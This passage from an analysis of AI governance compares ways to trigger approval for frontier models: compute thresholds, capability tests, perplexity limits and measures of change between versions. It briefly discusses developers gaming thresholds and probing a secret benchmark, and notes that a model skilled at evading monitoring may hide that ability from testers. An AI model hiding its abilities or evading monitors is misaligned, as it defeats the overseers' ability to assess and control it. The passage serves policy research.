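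California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the model crosses it only during reinforcement learning, the last stage, which accounts for 5 per cent of the total. Read literally, the rule starts to apply at the first checkpoint that the company saves after the crossing, about 80 per cent of the way through that stage. The checkpoint before it is not a frontier model, although the two may be almost identical.

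The company itself may have come under the law much earlier. If it planned all three stages from the start, it already intended to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations when it began pretraining, and it arguably became a frontier developer that day. If it added the reinforcement learning later because a rival had released something better, it became one only when it began that stage. The weights would be identical in both cases, so an outsider would need the company's planning documents to determine when it became a frontier developer.

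Suppose the company had also released the model after the second stage. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Training that version took only 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so on the plain wording the company wouldn't have had to publish a report for it. The company would have to publish one for the later version, but could keep selling the earlier version without a report.

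The company might also dispute that it had crossed the threshold. Applying the Commission's 30 per cent margin to the total after the second stage gives a range of 6.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 12.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The true total might already have passed 10<sup>26</sup> before reinforcement learning began, or might still be well short of it afterwards, since the compute used in that last stage is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. The Commission's notification form also calls for two significant figures, so the company would report 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup> as 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

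The total also depends on how the company counts reinforcement learning. If it trains once on every token the model generates, about a quarter of the 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP goes into generating attempts and the rest into adjusting the weights. Leaving out the attempts lowers the total to 9.975 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under the threshold. The phrase "computing for … reinforcement learning" in SB 53 probably includes the attempts, but the definition is not clear on this.

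Such details would matter more under an approval rule. If the company needed approval only for the stage that crosses the threshold, a refusal would leave it with a checkpoint that already contains 95 per cent of the planned computation. It could release that checkpoint, or carry out slightly less than 80 per cent of the planned reinforcement learning and stop just short of the threshold. A better rule would require approval for the whole plan where there is one. If a developer decides on further training later, the authority should review both the existing checkpoint and the proposed training.

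### Separate limits for later training

Some proposals set a separate, lower limit for training that starts from an existing model. California considered one in SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a threshold of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The continued training and reinforcement learning in the example above would still have fallen just below that threshold, at a combined 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

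Proposals for international treaties set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup>, and would monitor training from 10<sup>22</sup>. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10<sup>25</sup>. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit it above 10<sup>27</sup> and require a licence from 10<sup>25</sup>, as would Aguirre. Miotti and colleagues set no compute threshold for post-training, but would require a licence for modifications that increase capability.

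The reinforcement learning in the example would use fifty times the compute allowed by Scher and colleagues' post-training limit. A low limit makes sense if a FLOP of later training tends to change a model's behaviour more than a FLOP of pretraining, but it requires a legal boundary between the two. The 10 trillion extra tokens in the example could be classed as either training or post-training, and a developer would choose whichever label had the higher limit. The law could apply the lower limit to all training that begins from existing weights, but then a developer that paused pretraining and resumed it the next day would face a stricter rule than one that continued overnight. The post-training limit would also have to be cumulative, like the main one.

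Low limits are also harder to enforce. At half of their peak speed, 100 H100 chips would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a little over three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of this size fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Satellites can reliably detect data centres with around 10,000 or more such chips if nobody is trying to hide them. A domestic regulator has other methods, such as checking cloud companies' sales records, but it would still have to watch far more small projects than large ones.

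Miotti et al. and Aguirre would also limit processing speed. Under Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, training that reaches 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP must take at least 116 days, however the developer divides it into runs. An authority therefore has time to notice continuous training and doesn't have to decide where each stage begins.

### How well compute tracks capability

Compute thresholds are based on the observation that language models trained in similar ways get better with more computation. But the relationship is much weaker across different kinds of model. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and its guidelines describe models that could take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train but do only one thing, such as transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather.

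Later training weakens the link further, because even a small amount can turn a base model into a reasoning model, as it did for Olmo 3. Later training made up a far larger share of Composer 2's compute, but this difference doesn't establish a trend, because the Olmo team built a general model from scratch and Cursor adapted an existing one for software work. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* provides better evidence that reinforcement learning's share grows with model size, but it covers only very small models.

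Evidence about the strongest models is scarce because leading developers seldom publish their training compute, let alone how they divide it between stages. A cumulative count includes every stage but gives every FLOP the same weight, so 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning on finding software vulnerabilities counts the same as that amount of extra pretraining on ordinary web pages.

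### A first filter, and how it ages

The argument for using compute is that regulators can use it before anything better is available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. These reasons don't make compute a good measure of danger, so Bommasani and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

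EU law already works partly in this way. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with test results, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue in the meantime. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

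A developer that receives an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. Suppose the Commission exempts a model because it scores far below the leading ones, and six months of reinforcement learning then closes the gap. The developer would have to notify the Commission again, even though the model had already passed the compute threshold and was legally still the same model. An approval rule could work the same way, using compute to decide which developers must contact the authority and test results to decide which need its consent.

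Critics of compute thresholds reply that any fixed number goes out of date, though they disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a 2024 estimate that the computation used for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many that are well behind the leading ones. The same paper reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and reviewing it periodically.

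Koopmanschap and Barten argue instead that a threshold must fall over time to keep covering a dangerous capability, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach it. SB 53 acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may be needed.

The disagreement is about the purpose of the threshold. A threshold meant to single out the few most advanced developers should rise with their spending, while one meant to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fall as such models take less compute to train. A single number can't serve both purposes for long. The second seems more important for an approval rule, because approval is meant to prevent harm, and a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival trains a larger one. But a falling threshold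 brings in more developers each year, most of whose models will be harmless. This is a strong reason to add a test of capability as soon as there is a model to test.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended other parts of the AI Act but left the EU figure unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, still has 10<sup>25</sup> in Article 51. The Commission can also change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can revise its guidelines when practice calls for it. It appears to have done neither by early December 2026.

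California's procedure is slower. State officials must review the definition of a frontier model every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but they can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would then have to pass.

A law could instead set the threshold by formula, such as a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. The threshold would then keep pace with the leading developers without new legislation. But a company couldn't tell whether it needed approval without knowing how much computation its rivals had used, and the threshold would rise even as better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a dangerous model.

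## Triggering approval on measured capability

A capability trigger depends on how a model performs in tests, regardless of how much computation went into it. To write one, a regulator first names a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. It then chooses tests that stand in for that ability, since letting a model attack a real power station would be too dangerous. It sets a score or standard of judgement that counts as dangerous, and decides when developers must run the tests. Finally, it decides what developers must do in response to the result. Under an approval regime, the developer would have to wait for consent before taking some further step with the model.

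AI companies have written triggers like this for themselves. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels for each type of severe risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help when given suitable tools. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI makes these decisions itself, so this is not approval in the legal sense.

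A capability trigger suits continuous development because the same threshold applies however the developer made the model. Suppose three companies each produce a model that can break into a common type of web server. The first pretrained its model for three months, the second spent a week on reinforcement learning with an old base model, and the third distilled a rival's model. A capability threshold would cover all three without anyone having to decide whether each model was "new", while a compute threshold might cover only the first.

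A capability test gives no result until somebody runs it, so the law still has to specify when developers must test. It can only do that by referring to training runs, updates and releases, which are hard to define. Mistakes about when to require a test matter less than mistakes about when to require approval, because an unnecessary test takes some staff time and computation, while an unnecessary application for approval could delay a product for weeks.

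### How far below the danger level to set the alert

A model that improves continuously can cross a dangerous level between two tests. A regulator can allow for this by setting an alert level some way below the dangerous one. The margin between the two should be at least

M = g × (T + R) + e

Here g is the model's rate of improvement, T is the time between tests, and R is the time needed to run the tests and act on the results. The amount by which a test might understate the model's ability is e.

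The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests), can serve as a rough illustration. It measures general ability, not danger, but suppose a regulator decided that 160 was the dangerous level and a developer's model gained 1.25 points a month. If the developer tests the model every three months and needs another month to respond, the model could gain 5 points before anyone acts. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a true score could be 4.4 points above the estimate. Adding these gives a margin of 9.4 points, and subtracting that from 160 gives an alert level of 150.6.

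This margin is so wide that, at 1.25 points a month, the model would reach the alert level about seven and a half months before its estimated score reached 160. The authority would receive many applications for models that were not yet dangerous. Monthly testing would cut the margin to 6.9 points, but more frequent tests can't reduce the measurement error, which accounts for almost half of the original margin.

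The assumed growth rate is the least reliable part of the calculation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. If the growth in the example model's score sped up by 90 per cent just after a test, the score would rise by 9.5 points in four months instead of 5. A model that had tested just below the alert level could then have a true score of 164.5 by the time the developer acted.

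The trend across leading models is also a poor guide to how fast a single model improves in training, since one run of a few months can take a model from random output to near the frontier. Testing at calendar intervals therefore suits updates to a finished model better than pretraining. During pretraining, regulators could require a new test each time the compute used has grown by a set multiple.

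The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do. However, signatories choose the size of the margin, so two companies with identical models could reach different conclusions.

### Why an early test can mislead

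Tests on a half-trained model can be wrong by far more than the margin in the example. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After pretraining, they were about equally good at predicting text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At 1.25 points a month, a 22-point gain would take almost a year and a half.

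Testers can partly correct for this by *elicitation*, or trying to bring out a model's full ability. They might briefly fine-tune the checkpoint, give it tools and let it make many attempts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares 12 companies' policies. Seven had provisions on elicitation, and nine specified how often to evaluate. But a few days of elicitation can't reproduce months of reinforcement learning, so an early checkpoint needs a much larger margin than a finished model.

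Testing a finished model gives a more accurate answer, but too late to stop the developer from creating it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations. A rule requiring approval to create a model with Critical capabilities could not have helped, because Astra already existed when OpenAI learned that it might have them.

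The act that requires approval therefore has to be whatever the developer wants to do next, such as continuing to train the model, giving more staff access to it or releasing it. The alert level can let the authority decide earlier. If a developer needs consent to continue training once a checkpoint reaches 150.6, the authority can refuse before the model reaches 160. This works only while abilities grow at roughly the expected rate, and the developer would still have to protect the checkpoint from theft, because it is not far below the dangerous level.

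### What the companies and the EU code require

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, and to important agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that it uses only internally. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly. That last provision would be awkward in an approval law, because a developer has to test an update to find out whether its abilities increased unexpectedly.

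Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Its frontier safety page describes detecting these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". The company runs early-warning evaluations and, according to Google DeepMind (2025), applies safety and security measures before a model reaches one. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the addition but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

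An early warning is useful when a company expects to keep improving a model. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company thought a revised version might reach that level in the following months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the company's original policy paired each level with a set of protections. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This was one of the closest commitments by any company to an approval rule, although Anthropic itself would have given the approval.

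In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, quotes the company as saying the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is built largely around periodic risk reports and external review of them.

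Under the EU code, signatories run brief evaluations at points they choose during development and must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They must also reassess the model if they have reason to think their earlier conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what it can do. An approval law could copy this structure and require consent after each full assessment. But a company would still have to notice that its model had changed materially, which is less likely if it tests rarely.

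### When a model passes every test

Benchmarks also become less useful as models' scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A law passed in 2020 that required approval at 95 per cent would have looked strict, but no model could have reached that score without cheating.

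The statistics behind the Epoch index show why a test becomes less informative as it gets easier for models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses *item response theory*, which places models and tests on one scale. In a common version, a model's expected score on a test is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(c − d)</sup>)

where c is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Let a be 1. A model that improves from one unit below the difficulty of the test to one unit above it raises its score from 27 to 73 per cent. A model that improves by the same amount from three units above to five raises its score only from 95 to 99 per cent, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide.

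A model that can't break into a simple practice network almost certainly can't break into a bank, provided the testers tried hard enough. But breaking into the practice network doesn't show whether the model could break into a bank. Once a model passes all the easy tests for dangerous abilities, the company no longer has evidence that it is safe but still has no proof that it is dangerous, so people have to judge what it could do.

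For Astra, OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results, and concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. A statute would have to specify whether that is enough to require approval. If the authority had to prove that a model had reached the level, a developer could avoid approval by running weak tests. If the developer had to prove that its model had not reached the level, it would have a reason to build better tests, but nearly every leading model might soon need approval because developers could not rule the level out. Putting the burden on the developer would still be safer, since it has the model, the test records and most of the experts.

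A composite index avoids some of the trouble, because its makers can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. According to the same notes, Anthropic used its own version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its scaling policy. An index can show that models are improving faster than expected, but not whether a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the score averages that ability with many harmless ones.

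### A threshold that developers cannot see

Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities as its capability trigger. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains, the agencies that develop the benchmark also decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. Some questions might also lead attackers to real vulnerabilities.

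The drawback of an undisclosed threshold is that a developer can't privately test whether its model crosses it. It can run every public cyber benchmark and still not know whether the model is covered. Having to ask the government is tolerable under a voluntary framework, where a wrong guess breaks no law. Under an approval rule, a company couldn't know beforehand whether it was committing an offence unless it submitted every checkpoint. With a new checkpoint every five hours, Cursor would have to submit more than 140 a month.

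A regulator could keep the test questions secret but publish a description of the ability, some sample tasks and the pass mark, as school examiners do. Developers could then build similar tests and leave a margin for differences between their tests and the regulator's. The law could also protect a developer that had honestly run a public version of the test and stayed well below the pass mark, even if the model later scored higher on the secret version.

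The regulator could instead let developers submit checkpoints and tell them only whether each one is covered, but repeated answers would gradually reveal the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold fell within a 40-point range could narrow it to less than a point with six answers by submitting models of different strengths. This would do little harm if the developer then kept its models below the threshold, but it would be a serious problem if the developer trained a model to score below it while keeping the ability.

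### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. This is a much simpler basis for a limit than a test of dangerous abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

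*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal gives no figure for that limit and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limits would be set by an agreement between companies, but a law could require approval at each one.

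The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the actual tokens the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, … p<sub>N</sub>, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>)

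and perplexity is e raised to that power, when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Log-perplexity is also called *cross-entropy loss* or, when measured on a model fresh from pretraining, *pretraining loss*.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the case for this measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the various ways of developing a model mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the figures he released. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these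 are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

For an approval rule, perplexity has an advantage over most capability tests because developers can measure it throughout pretraining, and it usually falls smoothly enough to predict. The law could therefore require consent before a developer continued pretraining past, say, 0.70, and the developer would have warning before reaching the limit. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

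Choosing the number is difficult. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A regulator that chose 0.70 would be guessing what a model can do at that level.

A more basic objection is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his 4 December reply to Pachocki. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as having almost the same loss but scoring 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

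It also gives figures for OpenAI's models. The last two columns of this table show which of those models would meet two hypothetical triggers: a loss below 0.89 and an index score of at least 140.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Caught by loss trigger? | Caught by index trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
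| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The triggers give different results for three of the four models, and the loss trigger does not flag the most capable one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity rule could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period without requiring an application for approval.

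Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. The figure also depends on how the company's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each assign a sentence log-probabilities that add up to −20. The log-perplexity is 0.8 if the sentence is split into 25 tokens and 1.0 if it is split into 20, although both models predicted the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not differences in the choice of test text or in how closely it resembles the training data. Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the companies' published figures can be compared, because each company measures loss with its own code. An authority would need to run the same test on every model itself, using text that no developer had trained on.

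Kaplan also worries that developers who couldn't improve pretraining under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. They could also use the delay to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once the limit was raised.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). At a normal rate of 15 points a year, a model 10 points below a dangerous level would reach it in eight months. At 52 per cent of that rate, it would take about fifteen. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models, particularly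 if a limit led their developers to put all their effort into later training. A seven-month delay could still be valuable if developers used it to improve their safeguards.

Anthropic's alternative is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule could set a limit for each and require approval when a model reached any of them. With a capability limit of 140, the rule would cover o3 but could still miss GPT-4.5. The ability to evade monitoring is also especially hard to test, because a model that is good at it may be able to hide it from testers.

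## Measuring the change from an earlier version

Compute and capability thresholds apply to each version of a model separately. Once a model has passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or a capability score of 140, later versions will usually exceed that threshold too, even one that only corrects how the model writes dates. An authority that has already approved one version mainly needs to know how much the next one differs from it.

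The *delta* is the difference between a model and an earlier version of it, the *baseline*. Under a rule based on deltas, developers would need a new approval only for a large change. Some existing rules and company policies measure the delta by the computation added or by comparing the two versions' test results, while others only describe it in words such as "substantially modified".

### A third of the original compute

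The European Commission measures the change from the original model to decide when a *downstream modifier*, a company that changes somebody else's model, takes on a provider's legal duties for the result. Under a recital of the AI Act, modifying an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes responsible. The Commission holds the modifier responsible only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

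If the original model took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for example, a modifier becomes a provider once its own training passes 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It must then document its changes, summarise the data it used and adopt a copyright policy. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the new version. The modifier doesn't need anyone's consent. The test doesn't apply to the original developer, since the Commission treats all of that company's later training as work on the same model.

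The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, and training it on D′ further tokens takes about 6PD′. The ratio of the second figure to the first is D′/D, so model size cancels out. The modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

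Suppose one developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters and another trains one with 700 billion, both on 15 trillion tokens. Someone modifying either model would cross the line after training it on 5 trillion more tokens, although this takes 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for the small model and 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the large one. Under a fixed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, they could train the small model on about 24 trillion tokens but the large one on only about 240 billion.

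Modifiers often don't know the original figure, because leading developers seldom publish it. If a modifier can't know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold, which is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> (about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>) if it doesn't.

The substitute can be much stricter. If a model without systemic risk took 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, but one who doesn't can use only an eightieth of that. A developer could therefore subject downstream competitors to the stricter limit by keeping its training compute secret.

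An approval rule could easily use the one-third test, because a modifier can usually calculate the figure before it starts training. But there is little evidence for choosing one third. The Commission bases the figure on an expectation that this much training will change a model significantly, and that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effect on risk. In July 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications might meet the test yet. Cursor's Composer 2 seems to have met it since, because by the company's figure the later training used about nine times the threshold.

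A relative limit also allows very large changes to the largest models. If the original took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, another company could add 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> without becoming a provider. That addition alone exceeds California's compute threshold for a frontier model.

### Effective compute

Counting FLOP misses improvements in training methods. *Effective compute* corrects for these by estimating how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an older, fixed method. Suppose a company trained its last model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and then finds a method 2.5 times as efficient, which gets the same result with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If it trains its next model with the new method and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the FLOP count doubles, but effective compute rises fivefold to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

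The first safety policies of the leading companies used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version published that December, set the multiple at two. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would lead to three, six and two rounds of testing respectively. Anthropic also tested every three months, and Google DeepMind after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, because a multiple of compute could miss improvements from later training and tools.

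By May 2025, Anthropic was using a short preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a full assessment. A fourfold increase in effective compute still led to a full assessment, but Anthropic now measured the increase through tests in risk-relevant areas, against the last model it had fully assessed. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also led to a full assessment.

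Effective compute would be hard to use in law because it depends on how the developer measures performance. Measured by pretraining loss, for example, o3 represents hardly any increase in effective compute over GPT-4o, despite being much more capable. Capability tests would show the difference, but the developer would then have to convert the scores into an equivalent amount of computation, which adds uncertainty to scores that a regulator could have used directly. Outsiders would also struggle to check the figure without access to the developer's old training method and the results of its trial runs.

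Newer frameworks rely more on the calendar, releases and judgements about whether a change is "material". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, has no compute multiple. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its risk report after material changes, in line with the EU code. For its most capable models, it will also consider every six months whether to update the report. It won't update it if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

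xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, commits to a full assessment at least once a year. It may also run smaller tests at certain points, such as the release of an updated model. These commitments are easier to follow than a multiple of effective compute, but they leave the company to decide whether a change matters.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) still uses effective compute. It is a template for a hypothetical developer, and METR does not present it as its own recommendation. The developer in the template runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. If these tests reveal a material change in capabilities, the developer carries out a full assessment. An approval rule could use the same two steps, with light, frequent tests to find the few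 changes that need an official decision.

### Comparing how two versions behave

A more direct approach is to give both versions the same tests. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) describes two ways to measure the difference. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

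One method compares *capability profiles*. Testers give each version a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult the tasks are that it can handle. The *L1 distance* between two profiles is the sum of the differences:

d<sub>1</sub> = |C<sub>o,1</sub> − C<sub>a,1</sub>| + |C<sub>o,2</sub> − C<sub>a,2</sub>| + … + |C<sub>o,n</sub> − C<sub>a,n</sub>|

Here C<sub>o,1</sub> and C<sub>a,1</sub> are the original and altered models' levels in the first domain, and n is the number of domains. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the altered version has 5, 3, 4 and 4, the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 4.

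Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider the *Chebyshev distance*, which is the largest single difference (2 in this example). They prefer L1 because it includes every domain and can be added up over several changes. If one update raises a domain from level 2 to 3 and another raises it from 3 to 5, the distances of 1 and 2 add up to the overall distance of 3. If a later update reverses an earlier one, the sum is larger than the overall distance.

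L1 would need to be adjusted before an authority could use it to protect the public. It counts a loss of ability as much as a gain, so a quarter of the distance in the first example comes from a domain where the model got worse. It is also higher for a one-level rise in all four domains than for a three-level rise in one, although the second change might be more dangerous. The authority could count only increases and add a separate limit for each domain. Even then, a new skill as specific as breaking into industrial control systems may barely change the scores in four broad domains.

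The other method compares the two versions' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues introduced the measure, *CAPA* (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), in 2025. It measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would lead one to expect:

κ<sub>p</sub> = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

The observed agreement, c<sub>obs</sub>, uses the probability that each model gives to each possible answer. For every question, testers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. They then average the result over all questions. The expected agreement, c<sub>exp</sub>, is the figure for two unrelated models that are as accurate as these two. If every question has m options, it is

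c<sub>exp</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)(1 − a<sub>2</sub>) / (m − 1)

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. A CAPA score of 1 means that the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, 0 means that they agree only as often as unrelated models would, and −1 means that they disagree completely. If testers can't see the probabilities, they can treat each answer as certain. Goel and colleagues found this simpler version less informative.

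Suppose two versions each get 70 out of 100 four-option questions right, and they choose the same option on 64 of the questions. Treating each answer as certain, the observed agreement is 0.64. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. That is low for two versions of one model. But if both get the same share of questions right at every level of difficulty, the L1 distance between their capability profiles is 0.

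Two versions can also look very similar by CAPA when their profiles differ. Suppose the old version gets 60 of the 100 questions right, and the new version gives the same answers except on ten hard questions, which it now gets right. The observed agreement is 0.90 and the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.46, so CAPA is about 0.81. If the ten questions make up the next level of difficulty, the new version has still risen a whole level in its profile.

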